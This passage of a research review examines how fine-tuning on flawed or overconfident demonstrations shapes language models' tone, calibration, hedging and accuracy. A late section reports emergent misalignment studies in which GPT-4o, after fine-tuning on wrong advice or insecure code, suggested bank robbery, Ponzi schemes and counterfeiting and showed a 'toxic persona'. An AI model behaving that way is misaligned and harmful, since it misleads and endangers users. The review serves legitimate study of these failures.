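| Trained on 6,000 short factual answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31.

The copies matched ChatGPT's tone almost exactly. GPT-4, acting as judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the base model's answers, 99% of a copy's answers after training on 20 million tokens, and 98% of ChatGPT's own answers. The copies took longer to learn ChatGPT's layout. When ChatGPT used a list, they also used one 50% of the time after 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. Crowd workers' ratings of the copies soon stopped rising as the researchers added data, but larger base models did get better ratings.

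For one prompt, ChatGPT and the copy had to explain how actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods, improve on an older method. Both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the copy's was wrong throughout. A crowd worker who has never studied the subject is unlikely to be able to tell which answer is more accurate.

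The drop in Natural Questions scores probably overstates how much knowledge the copies lost. The test counts only exact matches with a reference answer, so a model trained to reply in conversational paragraphs can lose points on facts it still has. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests. Practice in the right format may explain much of the gain from the 6,000 short answers. The study is good evidence that the copies learned ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge, but weaker evidence that they lost knowledge they already had.

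Copying ChatGPT is also only partly comparable to copying a person who doesn't know the subject. ChatGPT had more knowledge than its copies, so it resembles the pharmacist, whose certainty is usually justified. An untrained contractor may be certain and wrong, and may contradict something the model has already learned. ChatGPT's tone was also very consistent, while some of the 40 contractors will hedge, giving the model a mixture of tones to imitate. The finding that models learn a tone easily probably still applies, since the copies needed no knowledge of a subject to sound sure about it.

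### Which words fine-tuning changes

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, looked for the effects of fine-tuning word by word. For each word in a fine-tuned model's answer, they gave its base model the question and the preceding words, then checked how highly the base model ranked that word. Suppose an answer about a drug's dose begins "Take 20". If the base model also ranked "20" first after "Take", the number probably came from its original training, but if it ranked "20" tenth, the number came from fine-tuning.

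Which words changed depended on the training method. LoRA, a popular method that takes little compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. It mainly changed words that open a sentence, such as "However", and words of style, such as "typically". Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, changed words of every kind, though the changes were still largest at the start of a sentence. For Llama 2 7B, the divergence between the fully fine-tuned and base models' probabilities was 1.08 over the first 5% of each sentence and 0.59 over the rest. With LoRA, the figures were 0.48 and 0.13.

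Writers often put "I think" or "It may be" at the start of a sentence, so even light fine-tuning affects the words that express certainty. LoRA seems to protect somewhat against a contractor's wrong facts, since most of the answer still comes from the base model, but it probably protects much less against the contractor's tone.

Full fine-tuning sometimes also led models to use facts from training answers where they didn't belong. Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 answers written by people, and asked it for the longest and shortest words in English. It answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". One training answer gave Hooptown USA as a nickname for Spokane, and another mentioned the atom in explaining how cryptic crosswords work.

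Human experts marked the false or irrelevant passages in the models' answers, and about 72% of the marked phrases occurred in the training data. That figure alone is weak evidence of copying, because short, common phrases turn up by chance in thousands of answers. Stronger evidence is that for about 89% of the tokens in those phrases, the base model would have ranked a different token first.

A model can also copy the thoroughness of its training answers. LIMA's training answers, many of them from internet forums, are long and well informed. After full fine-tuning on them, Llama 2 7B gave long answers even when it lacked the information to fill them. When asked about Einstein's major works after 1915, it began sensibly, then listed invented papers on the quantum theory of the zinc atom and the silver atom. The invented biographical details that Kang and colleagues reported show the same pattern.

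Ghosh and colleagues then had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers and trained a second model on the short versions. Four experts found that in 32.5% of the comparisons, the first model had made something up to prolong its answer and the second had not. In another 18%, the first model got the central facts wrong and the second did not. But the experts had to sort each pair into one of five categories, none of which covered cases where only the second model's answer was wrong. The comparison therefore shows that imitating long answers can lead a model to make things up, but not how many errors training on shorter answers would prevent overall.

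### Tests of the claim that fine-tuning teaches style

Tests since *LIMA* give good support to its claim that fine-tuning teaches style, but less to its claim that fine-tuning teaches little else. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which format and style stopped improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the superficial part of what their fully trained counterparts had learned. This was enough for safe and inoffensive answers, but the base models still did worse than the fully trained ones on math problems and TruthfulQA. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) concludes that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier studies suggested.

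*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that SFT changes how confidently a model responds, but not where it stores facts. If that is right, a developer's main concern is the tone of a contractor's answers. But Ghosh and colleagues' "Hooptown" example and the new facts that Kaplan and colleagues' model learned are evidence that models also learn content from the answers, at least with full fine-tuning.

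Part of the trouble is deciding what counts as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposes measuring how much information a model still needs before it can do a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P,\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here *T* is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights, and *P* a program that can use those weights. The complexity *C* is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. The program may contain training examples, extra weights or a well-chosen prompt. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. With access to a pretrained model, programs of about 151 kilobytes reached strong performance on some tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions. The best scores could still require programs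 of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores, so post-training had made existing abilities much easier to use.

If a drug's name and dose take up 50 bytes, 151 kilobytes can hold about 3,000 doses, whether or not they are correct. Fine-tuning that is superficial by this measure could therefore still teach a model every mistake in a contractor's answers about medicine.

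### Calibration in base models and chat models

A model's calibration can be good or bad regardless of how confident its answers sound to users, because researchers can compute the model's confidence from probabilities that never appear in the answers.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 70 of 100 answers about corvadine are 20 mg, however worded, the model's confidence in 20 mg is 70%. By this measure, base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Chat models, which had further training, were not reliably calibrated.

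Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration by their training loss. Suppose a model answers many questions with two possible answers each, and it always assigns 70% probability to its top answer but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, and training should find such a simple improvement. The argument depends on the model being able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It can't do this when it reaches the answer through step-by-step reasoning, and in the experiments, base models that reasoned this way were poorly calibrated.

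SFT uses the same loss, so it too should favor calibration, but toward whatever the demonstrators write, whether or not it is true.

Comparisons of public models suggest that post-training as a whole makes calibration worse. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning in various open models. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found greater overconfidence in every language it tested, including ones unlikely to appear in the tuning data. Overconfidence across so many languages looks more like a general tendency than the effect of particular answers. But public models described as "instruction-tuned" may also have had preference training and reinforcement learning, not only SFT, so these comparisons don't isolate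 the effect of the demonstrations.

### Calibration after SFT alone

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested supervised fine-tuning (SFT) separately, on translation, reading comprehension and math. Combining these three tasks with six models and 12 ways of computing confidence gave 216 comparisons. Calibration got worse in 112 of them (43 statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant), so SFT did not consistently improve or worsen calibration.

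The study uses "calibration" to mean something closer to ranking. It discards the least confident answers first and measures how quickly the average quality of the remaining answers improves. A model can score perfectly on this measure even if all its confidence figures are 30 points too high. The starting point is also a poor baseline, because a model that hasn't yet learned the task may not produce real answers to rank. Between the first and last passes over the training data, calibration got worse in 110 of the 216 cases, but only two of those declines were significant. None of the three tasks mainly requires recalling facts from memory.

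Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, got a much more favorable result for SFT. They trained the chat model Qwen 3 4B further by three methods on the same data, covering seven tasks:

| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
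| DPO, a form of preference training | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Xie and colleagues conclude that SFT produces good calibration and that reward-based training produces overconfidence. The table supports the first claim, at least for demonstrations like theirs, but gives less support to the second, since both reward-based methods ended with a lower calibration error than the starting model. Xie and colleagues attribute that to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy without changing how the model assigns confidence to its answers. Qwen 3 4B had also already been through reinforcement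 learning, so the experiment mainly shows that SFT can correct overconfidence caused by earlier training.

The demonstrations were also unusually good. For open questions, the training data included the follow-up "Is this answer correct?", so the model was trained to judge answers as well as give them. Contractors' demonstrations rarely include this follow-up, and a contractor who didn't know the subject would often answer it incorrectly.

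In a side result, Xie and colleagues found that training the model on the original written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training it on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%. They chose the model's own solutions because these disturb its reasoning and style less. An answer that suits a human reader can evidently be a poor example for a model that has a better method of its own.

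### Overconfidence from facts the model knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that training a model on answers it already knew made its computed confidence too high, while training it on answers it didn't know did not, which is the opposite of what the argument from imitation suggests. They used Gekhman and colleagues' method to sort multiple-choice science questions into ones that Llama 3 8B knew and ones it didn't, then built six training sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known.

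The model's calibration got worse as its training set contained more known questions, both on the same kind of question and on two other tests. Even replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones made it worse. When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising and ended up averaging more than 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a score of 0.85 compared with 0.77 after training on known questions.

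The way the sets were chosen may partly explain this. Known questions are, by definition, ones the model tends to get right. When it trains only on these, its first choice is almost always correct, so the loss keeps falling as its confidence approaches 100%. If its first choice is right on only 80% of new questions, it ends up overconfident by nearly 20 points. Unknown questions keep confidence down because the training answer often differs from the model's first choice.

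A contractor's mistake about a drug the model knows also contradicts the model's first choice. Training on such mistakes should therefore also lower the probability the model gives that choice, although for a bad reason, and would leave its wording as certain as before. The model could give 20 mg a probability of only 70% and still write "Take 20 mg daily". Wang and colleagues measured probabilities on multiple-choice questions, whereas the argument from imitation is about what a model writes when it can hedge or decline, so their findings and the argument can both be right.

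Their result complicates the obvious remedy of keeping only demonstrations that the model already knows. Doing so might prevent some forgetting and invented detail, but it could also make the model's probabilities less useful for detecting errors. Removing known material isn't a dependable remedy either. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the known questions, calibration improved on one test and got worse on another. Their models had already been instruction-tuned, so a base model might respond differently.

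### Hedges and the people who rate them

Users don't see a model's probabilities, and they treat an unhedged answer as a confident one. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on a plain "It's" about as often. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Most readers will likewise take a contractor's "Take 20 mg daily" as certain, even though the contractor hasn't claimed to be.

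Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3 to find out which stage of training makes models hedge less. They asked each version to answer questions and say how sure it was. The base version and the version fine-tuned on demonstrations (SFT) both used more hedges than expressions of certainty. In the version trained on human preferences, expressions of certainty were more common. In this family, then, the confident manner appeared after preference training rather than after SFT. The evidence comes from a single family, because the Llama 2 comparison was between base models and chat models that had gone through both stages.

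Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in four public datasets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so the raters leaned toward plain statements with neither.

The difference is small, and raters' dislike of uncertainty may not fully explain it. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers worded with certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. If hedged answers in the rating data were also wrong more often, a rater who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected them more often.

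A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. It gave an average score of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to expressions of certainty and −1.86 to hedges. The test replies were openings such as "I think it's", so the scores reflect the wording alone and don't show whether the reward model would prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. Still, reinforcement learning with such a reward model would push an assistant to drop its hedges, including any that its demonstrators had used well.

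No one seems to have published a count of hedges or abstentions in a large set of demonstrations. If demonstrations contained hedges as often as the preferred texts did, about 600 of InstructGPT's 13,000 would have had one. Even an exact count would not show whether the hedges were responses to questions the model couldn't answer, which determines whether it can learn anything useful from them.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) offers indirect evidence by testing the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. It measured how many questions the model declined to answer out of those that called for abstention. The model improved in most situations through SFT and then preference training, but its abstention on questions that leave out necessary information dropped sharply during SFT. The final stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, made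 abstention worse again. *AbstentionBench* suggests adding more prompts with missing information to the demonstrations. Demonstrations whose writers always supply the missing assumption and answer anyway would plausibly cause a drop like the one during SFT, though the benchmark doesn't establish that this was the cause.

### How often current models guess

Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets models decline to answer. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model that never declines has a rate of 100%, and one that declines whenever it would have been wrong has a rate of 0%.

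The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers overall. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 20, which makes 12 wrong answers. A second model answers 30 correctly and guesses wrongly on 20% of the other 70, which makes 14. The second model is better at declining but still gives slightly more wrong answers. The rates also cover different questions for each model, since the questions left over for a model that knows more are more obscure.

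A high guessing rate doesn't show that a model's demonstrators bluffed. Companies don't publish the demonstrations behind their leading models or say which writers knew their subjects, and the models differ in their base training, rewards and effort settings. Later training stages can also reverse what the demonstrations taught, as InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA suggest. Two models trained on identical demonstrations could therefore guess at very different rates if only one was penalized for wrong answers during reinforcement learning. To trace a guessing rate to the demonstrations, an outside researcher would need the demonstrations and copies of the model from just before and just after SFT. *AbstentionBench* could compare stages only because Tülu 3's developers had released those copies.

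## Experiments with wrong answers and less able demonstrators

Outside researchers can't inspect the demonstrations used to train a leading model, but they can train a model on flawed demonstrations of their own. In these experiments, some models outperformed every demonstrator they learned from, and one began recommending bank robbery. The outcome depends largely on whether the errors in the demonstrations have anything in common.

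### When errors average out

Suppose that many contractors answer the same question about a drug, and 60% of them write the right dose while the rest split evenly among four wrong doses, at 10% each. A model that learns these frequencies is right 60% of the time if it samples from them, and always right if it gives its most probable answer. But if 60% of the contractors share a misconception and write the same wrong dose, the most probable answer is always wrong.

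The right answer can be the most common one without a majority. If 30% of the writers give it and the rest split evenly over seven wrong doses, each wrong dose gets only 10%.

Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its more probable answers. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always gives the most probable answer. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With the contractors' scattered errors, this raises the share of right answers from 60% to 90%. But if 60% of the contractors share a misconception and the other 40% are right, it raises the share of wrong answers from 60% to 69%.

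Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a model that perfectly learns the mixture of its writers' answers and samples from it can't beat the best writer, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature, the model nearly always gives the most probable answer and can beat them all, even if each writer knows only one field. For example, a pharmacist, a lawyer and a mechanic could each answer equal numbers of questions from all three fields. If they are always right in their own field and guess at random among ten answers in the other two, each is right 40% of the time. On any one question, the right answer gets 40% of the combined probability and each wrong one gets less than 7%, so the most probable answer is always right.

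Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small language models to continue the written records of human games, without giving them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature close to 0, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training games. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the lower temperature kept the model from blundering.

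The third model didn't surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who often slips, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who slips. The stronger players' moves also varied less in positions that came up often, so there was less variation to average out. The rule in *What Broke & Why* that a copy can at best equal its demonstrator is therefore false in general, but a copy gains little from demonstrators who all make the same mistakes.

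Averaging also needs several answers that bear on the same question. Chess positions resemble each other, so a model can combine what thousands of players did in similar ones. The dose of corvadine is an isolated fact, and a training set will usually contain only one contractor's answer about it. Only what the base model learned from its original training text can then counteract the answer "200 mg".

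### Errors in long answers

A long answer gives random errors more chances to occur. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert whose every step may be replaced by noise:

$$\pi_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

Here π* is what the expert would do without errors, ν is the noise, and η is the chance of noise at each step. An answer of *H* steps contains no noise with probability (1 − η)^*H*. If η is 2%, this probability is 13% for answers of 100 steps and about one in 24,000 for answers of 500 steps. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recorded demonstrations a learner needs can grow with length as steeply as this probability falls, even if the learner knows what the noise looks like. The amount of demonstration needed grows far more slowly if the learner writes its own answers and the noisy expert supplies a next step at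 each point.

In one experiment, a model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing out each intermediate result. When the expert made no errors, the model learned fastest with ordinary SFT. A noisy expert had a 20% chance of error at each token and produced only random tokens after its first error. The model learned nothing from SFT on more than a million of this expert's answers, but it reached perfect accuracy with a method that queried the same expert about the model's own attempts.

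People don't make mistakes like this. A contractor who writes a wrong dose still writes sensible sentences afterwards, and a chess player who blunders still plays reasonable moves, which may be why models can learn chess from games full of errors. The result is therefore a worst case, and it matters more for long reasoning than for a one-line answer about a drug.

If nobody knows what the noise looks like, it may be impossible to recover the clean expert at all. Sriraman and colleagues guarantee success in this case only for an expert with one fixed answer, and only if

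$$\eta\,(1+\rho) < 1$$

where ρ is the largest share of the noise that falls on any one answer. The contractors with scattered errors have η = 0.4 and ρ = 0.25, which gives 0.5, so the guarantee holds. With a misconception that 60% share, η is 0.6 and ρ is 1, which gives 1.2. No number of such answers would show which dose is right.

### Strong models with weaker teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how much a strong model can gain from a teacher that knows less than it does. The OpenAI team first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model on those labels. A second copy of the large model, trained on correct answers, showed what it could do with good teaching. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

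$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If a teacher scores 60%, a student trained on its answers scores 75%, and a student trained on correct answers scores 90%, the first student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. A student that copied all of its teacher's errors would recover none of it.

| Task | What the weak teacher supplied | Share of the gap recovered |
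|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | A choice between two answers | More than 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | A move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Comparing answers to ChatGPT users | Which of two answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less on chess puzzles. Results were weakest when the task was to compare answers, as Google's and OpenAI's contractors do when they rate replies. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human ratings alone may work poorly once models are far more capable than the people who rate them.

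The students copied some of their teachers' errors. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

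Burns and colleagues reduced this copying by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the largest student and the weakest teacher, this raised the typical share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student already had much of the ability and was losing it by copying the teacher. The method relies on knowing roughly how often each answer should occur, so it suits a choice between two options much better than a written reply.

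In further tests, Burns and colleagues kept the teacher's error rate fixed and changed which questions it got wrong. When the errors fell at random, students did much better than their labels. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn, students picked up the errors much faster. In an extreme version, the researchers added the weak teacher's opinion of the answer to the end of each question, so the student could copy the teacher by reading that text. The student then recovered about 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% without the added text.

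A small model's errors come from its limited ability and seem to be hard for larger models to reproduce. Human errors may be easier to reproduce, because Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behavior well. Common misconceptions also appear throughout the text that base models are trained on, so a student model may already be able to predict what a layperson would say about vitamins or tenants' rights. The share recovered could therefore be lower with human teachers than with small models.

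Their other main reservation is that the large models' original training included text by human experts, which may have made their abilities unusually easy to bring out, while future models may have abilities that no human text demonstrates. This matters less for contractors. When a contractor writes about a common drug, the model's original training very likely included what pharmacologists wrote about it.

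*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports these findings with theory and smaller experiments. It derives limits on the student's errors in classification tasks and concludes that they depend mainly on the teacher's accuracy and calibration. It also concludes that training the student for too long makes it fit the teacher's mistakes. Calibration is relevant to contractors who never hedge. In most of Burns and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's labels were probabilities, such as 70% for one answer, so they included the teacher's uncertainty. An unhedged answer such as "Take 200 mg daily" doesn't show how sure the contractor was.

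### Easy questions with reliable answers

A company could instead ask its contractors only questions they can answer correctly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models answer hard questions after learning from easy questions, from hard questions or from no examples. The questions covered school and college science, trivia and math problems, and the researchers ranked them by difficulty, using measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps.

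Easy examples usually gave between 70% and 100% of the improvement that hard examples did. For the base model Llama 2 70B, high-school science examples worked about as well on college questions as college examples did. Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples are enough to bring out knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. They used at most a few hundred training examples, and sometimes only ten in the prompt, so the model can't have learned college science from them.

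The researchers then added errors to the labels, making hard questions twice as likely as easy ones to have a wrong label. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy set gave better results on hard questions than training on the hard set. An error rate of 20% is plausible for specialized questions, since even experts get more than a quarter of the items wrong on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A layperson's answers to familiar questions are therefore probably better training material than the same person's attempts at pharmacology.

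The benefit shrinks as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grows. Training on eighth-grade science questions gave 74% of the improvement on college questions, and training on third-grade questions gave 57%. Burns and colleagues found a clearer limit in chess. Training on easy puzzles improved a model's average score, but on the hardest puzzles the model did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

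Both studies counted right answers but didn't test whether the model could tell when to decline to answer. If every demonstration answers an easy question correctly, none shows what to do when a question is too hard. An earlier experiment on multiple-choice questions found that training only on answers a model already knows can also make it overconfident.

### Reasoning that reaches the wrong answer

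Wrong demonstrations do surprisingly little harm when they consist of long step-by-step reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on about 4,600 worked solutions to math problems by another model. They damaged the solutions in several ways and compared average scores on four math tests:

| Training solutions | Average score |
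|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers gave two thirds of the benefit of training on correct ones. The remaining difference is uncertain, because most of it comes from three problems on one 30-question exam. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learns the structure of the reasoning, such as checking a result and going back after an error, far more than the content of individual steps.

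Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They had one model attempt 3,000 math problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 solutions with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. Base models trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the right ones, and improved 94.7% as much. On tests of science, coding and general knowledge, the two groups scored within about one percentage point of each other.

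Training on wrong solutions raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy on those same problems by 21.5 points, to 34.6%, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. A model that had memorized the wrong answers should have done badly on these problems. Training only on problems that a model could already solve also improved its results on new ones. Yu and colleagues argue that such demonstrations mainly teach a way of working, which the model then applies to knowledge it already has. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), a more recent distillation study, likewise found that student models trained on all of a teacher's reasoning did better than those trained only on solutions with correct final answers.

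A model's wrong solutions can be better training material than a person's correct ones. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small base models on solutions to competition math problems written by humans or by a larger model. Gemma 2 2B reached 17% with the human solutions and up to 23% with the larger model's. Even the larger model's solutions with wrong final answers led to better results than the human ones. The base model assigned lower probabilities to the human solutions from the start, and results improved when a language model paraphrased them, which suggests that unfamiliar wording was part of the problem.

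Correctness mattered much more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. *Shape of Thought* reports accuracy of 34% to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. The models could solve almost none of these puzzles before training, so they had little existing ability to rely on. The study also cites earlier work in which models tolerated many isolated slips, such as miscalculations, but were sensitive to even a few logical errors that spoiled all the following steps.

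A model can learn the behavior in a demonstration even when the content is wrong. A long solution with a wrong result may contain dozens of valid steps and show a sound method, so a model can learn from it to work through a problem and check the result. These results don't make a contractor's wrong dose harmless. "Take 200 mg daily" has no valid steps and its only factual content is false, so the behavior a model can learn from it is stating a number without checking.

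### Bad advice and wider misbehavior

Wrong answers can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious replies to ordinary questions after it was fine-tuned on code with deliberate security flaws, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested whether bad advice has the same effect. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question.

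The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and asked them 44 unrelated questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Whatever the field, training on wrong advice led to some misaligned replies and training on correct advice led to none. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

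Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers in sets of 6,000. Wider misbehavior appeared in the health set when 25% of the answers were wrong, and in the code set when 75% were insecure. A change inside the model appeared at 5%, when the test questions did not yet reveal any misbehavior. They warn that these figures are not safe limits, because other experiments have altered models' behavior with a much smaller share of bad data.

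If 12.4% of InstructGPT's demonstrations answered open questions and half of those answers were wrong, wrong answers would have made up about 6% of the set. That is above the level at which the internal change appeared in the OpenAI study and well below the level at which behavior changed. The comparison is rough because the OpenAI study's training sets each covered a single subject and their wrong answers were deliberate.

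### The kind of author a model infers

Wang and colleagues attribute the wider misbehavior to the characters a base model has learned to imitate. Internet text is written in the voices of many kinds of characters, including experts, pranksters and fictional villains, and a model must infer which kind is writing to predict the next word well. Fine-tuning on bad advice can lower the loss by strengthening a character who would give such advice, which also makes the model more likely to show that character's other habits.

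The researchers looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which in ordinary text responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, was more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned replies, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the behavior, because the researchers changed it directly.

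Two further results fit the explanation. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused wider misbehavior, although the reward contained no text to imitate, and some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, training on only about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misbehavior, as one would expect if the earlier fine-tuning had strengthened an existing character instead of building a new one.

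The explanation resembles a calculation of odds, though training doesn't carry it out explicitly. Suppose a saboteur is at first 1% as likely as an honest but mistaken author. If a saboteur is three times as likely to write a particular wrong answer, each such answer triples the odds of a saboteur, and after five the saboteur is more than twice as likely as the honest author. If honest laypeople make the mistakes three times as often as saboteurs do, each answer makes the saboteur less likely. What a model infers from wrong answers should therefore depend on the kind of mistakes they contain.

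### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Wang and colleagues partly compared the two kinds of error by fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed text that people had written. One set contained insecure code from public repositories, and another contained poor answers to math questions. A third covered many subjects, but its questions were flawed, for example by referring to a missing graph, so it didn't test wrong answers.

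The human data did not produce the same effect. After a few training steps, some models became slightly incoherent, and some of their garbled replies counted as misaligned. Among the models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned. The toxic persona feature was barely active, and flawed data gave only slightly and inconsistently worse results than good data. Incoherence decreased when GPT-4o slightly reworded the human answers. As with the math solutions in *Shape of Thought*, part of the problem was that people write differently from the model.

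The contrast is clearest for code, since deliberately insecure code caused wider misbehavior and real programmers' insecure code did not. But the two sets also differed in other ways, because the human code came without its surrounding context or an original request, so GPT-4o generated a request for it. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that some human data could cause the full effect. They also didn't test wrong health or legal advice written by people who believed it, which is the case closest to an untrained contractor's answers.

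In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced these features back to web documents about villains, domination and harmful acts. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause wider misbehavior, but fine-tuning on instructions and responses that a model had derived from them did. This could be because a model wrote the responses, or because they had the form of an assistant's answers. Which explanation is right matters here, because contractors' demonstrations are written by humans but have the form of an assistant's answers.

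Deliberate errors differ from honest ones in ways that a model could detect. GPT-4o's subtly wrong answers combine technical detail with a false claim, which suggests an author who knows the subject and is misleading the reader. A contractor who knows little about drugs usually shows it in other ways, such as vague wording or a missing warning. Honest mistakes also appear alongside the writer's sound answers on subjects they know, while most of the experiments on bad advice used datasets in which every answer was wrong.

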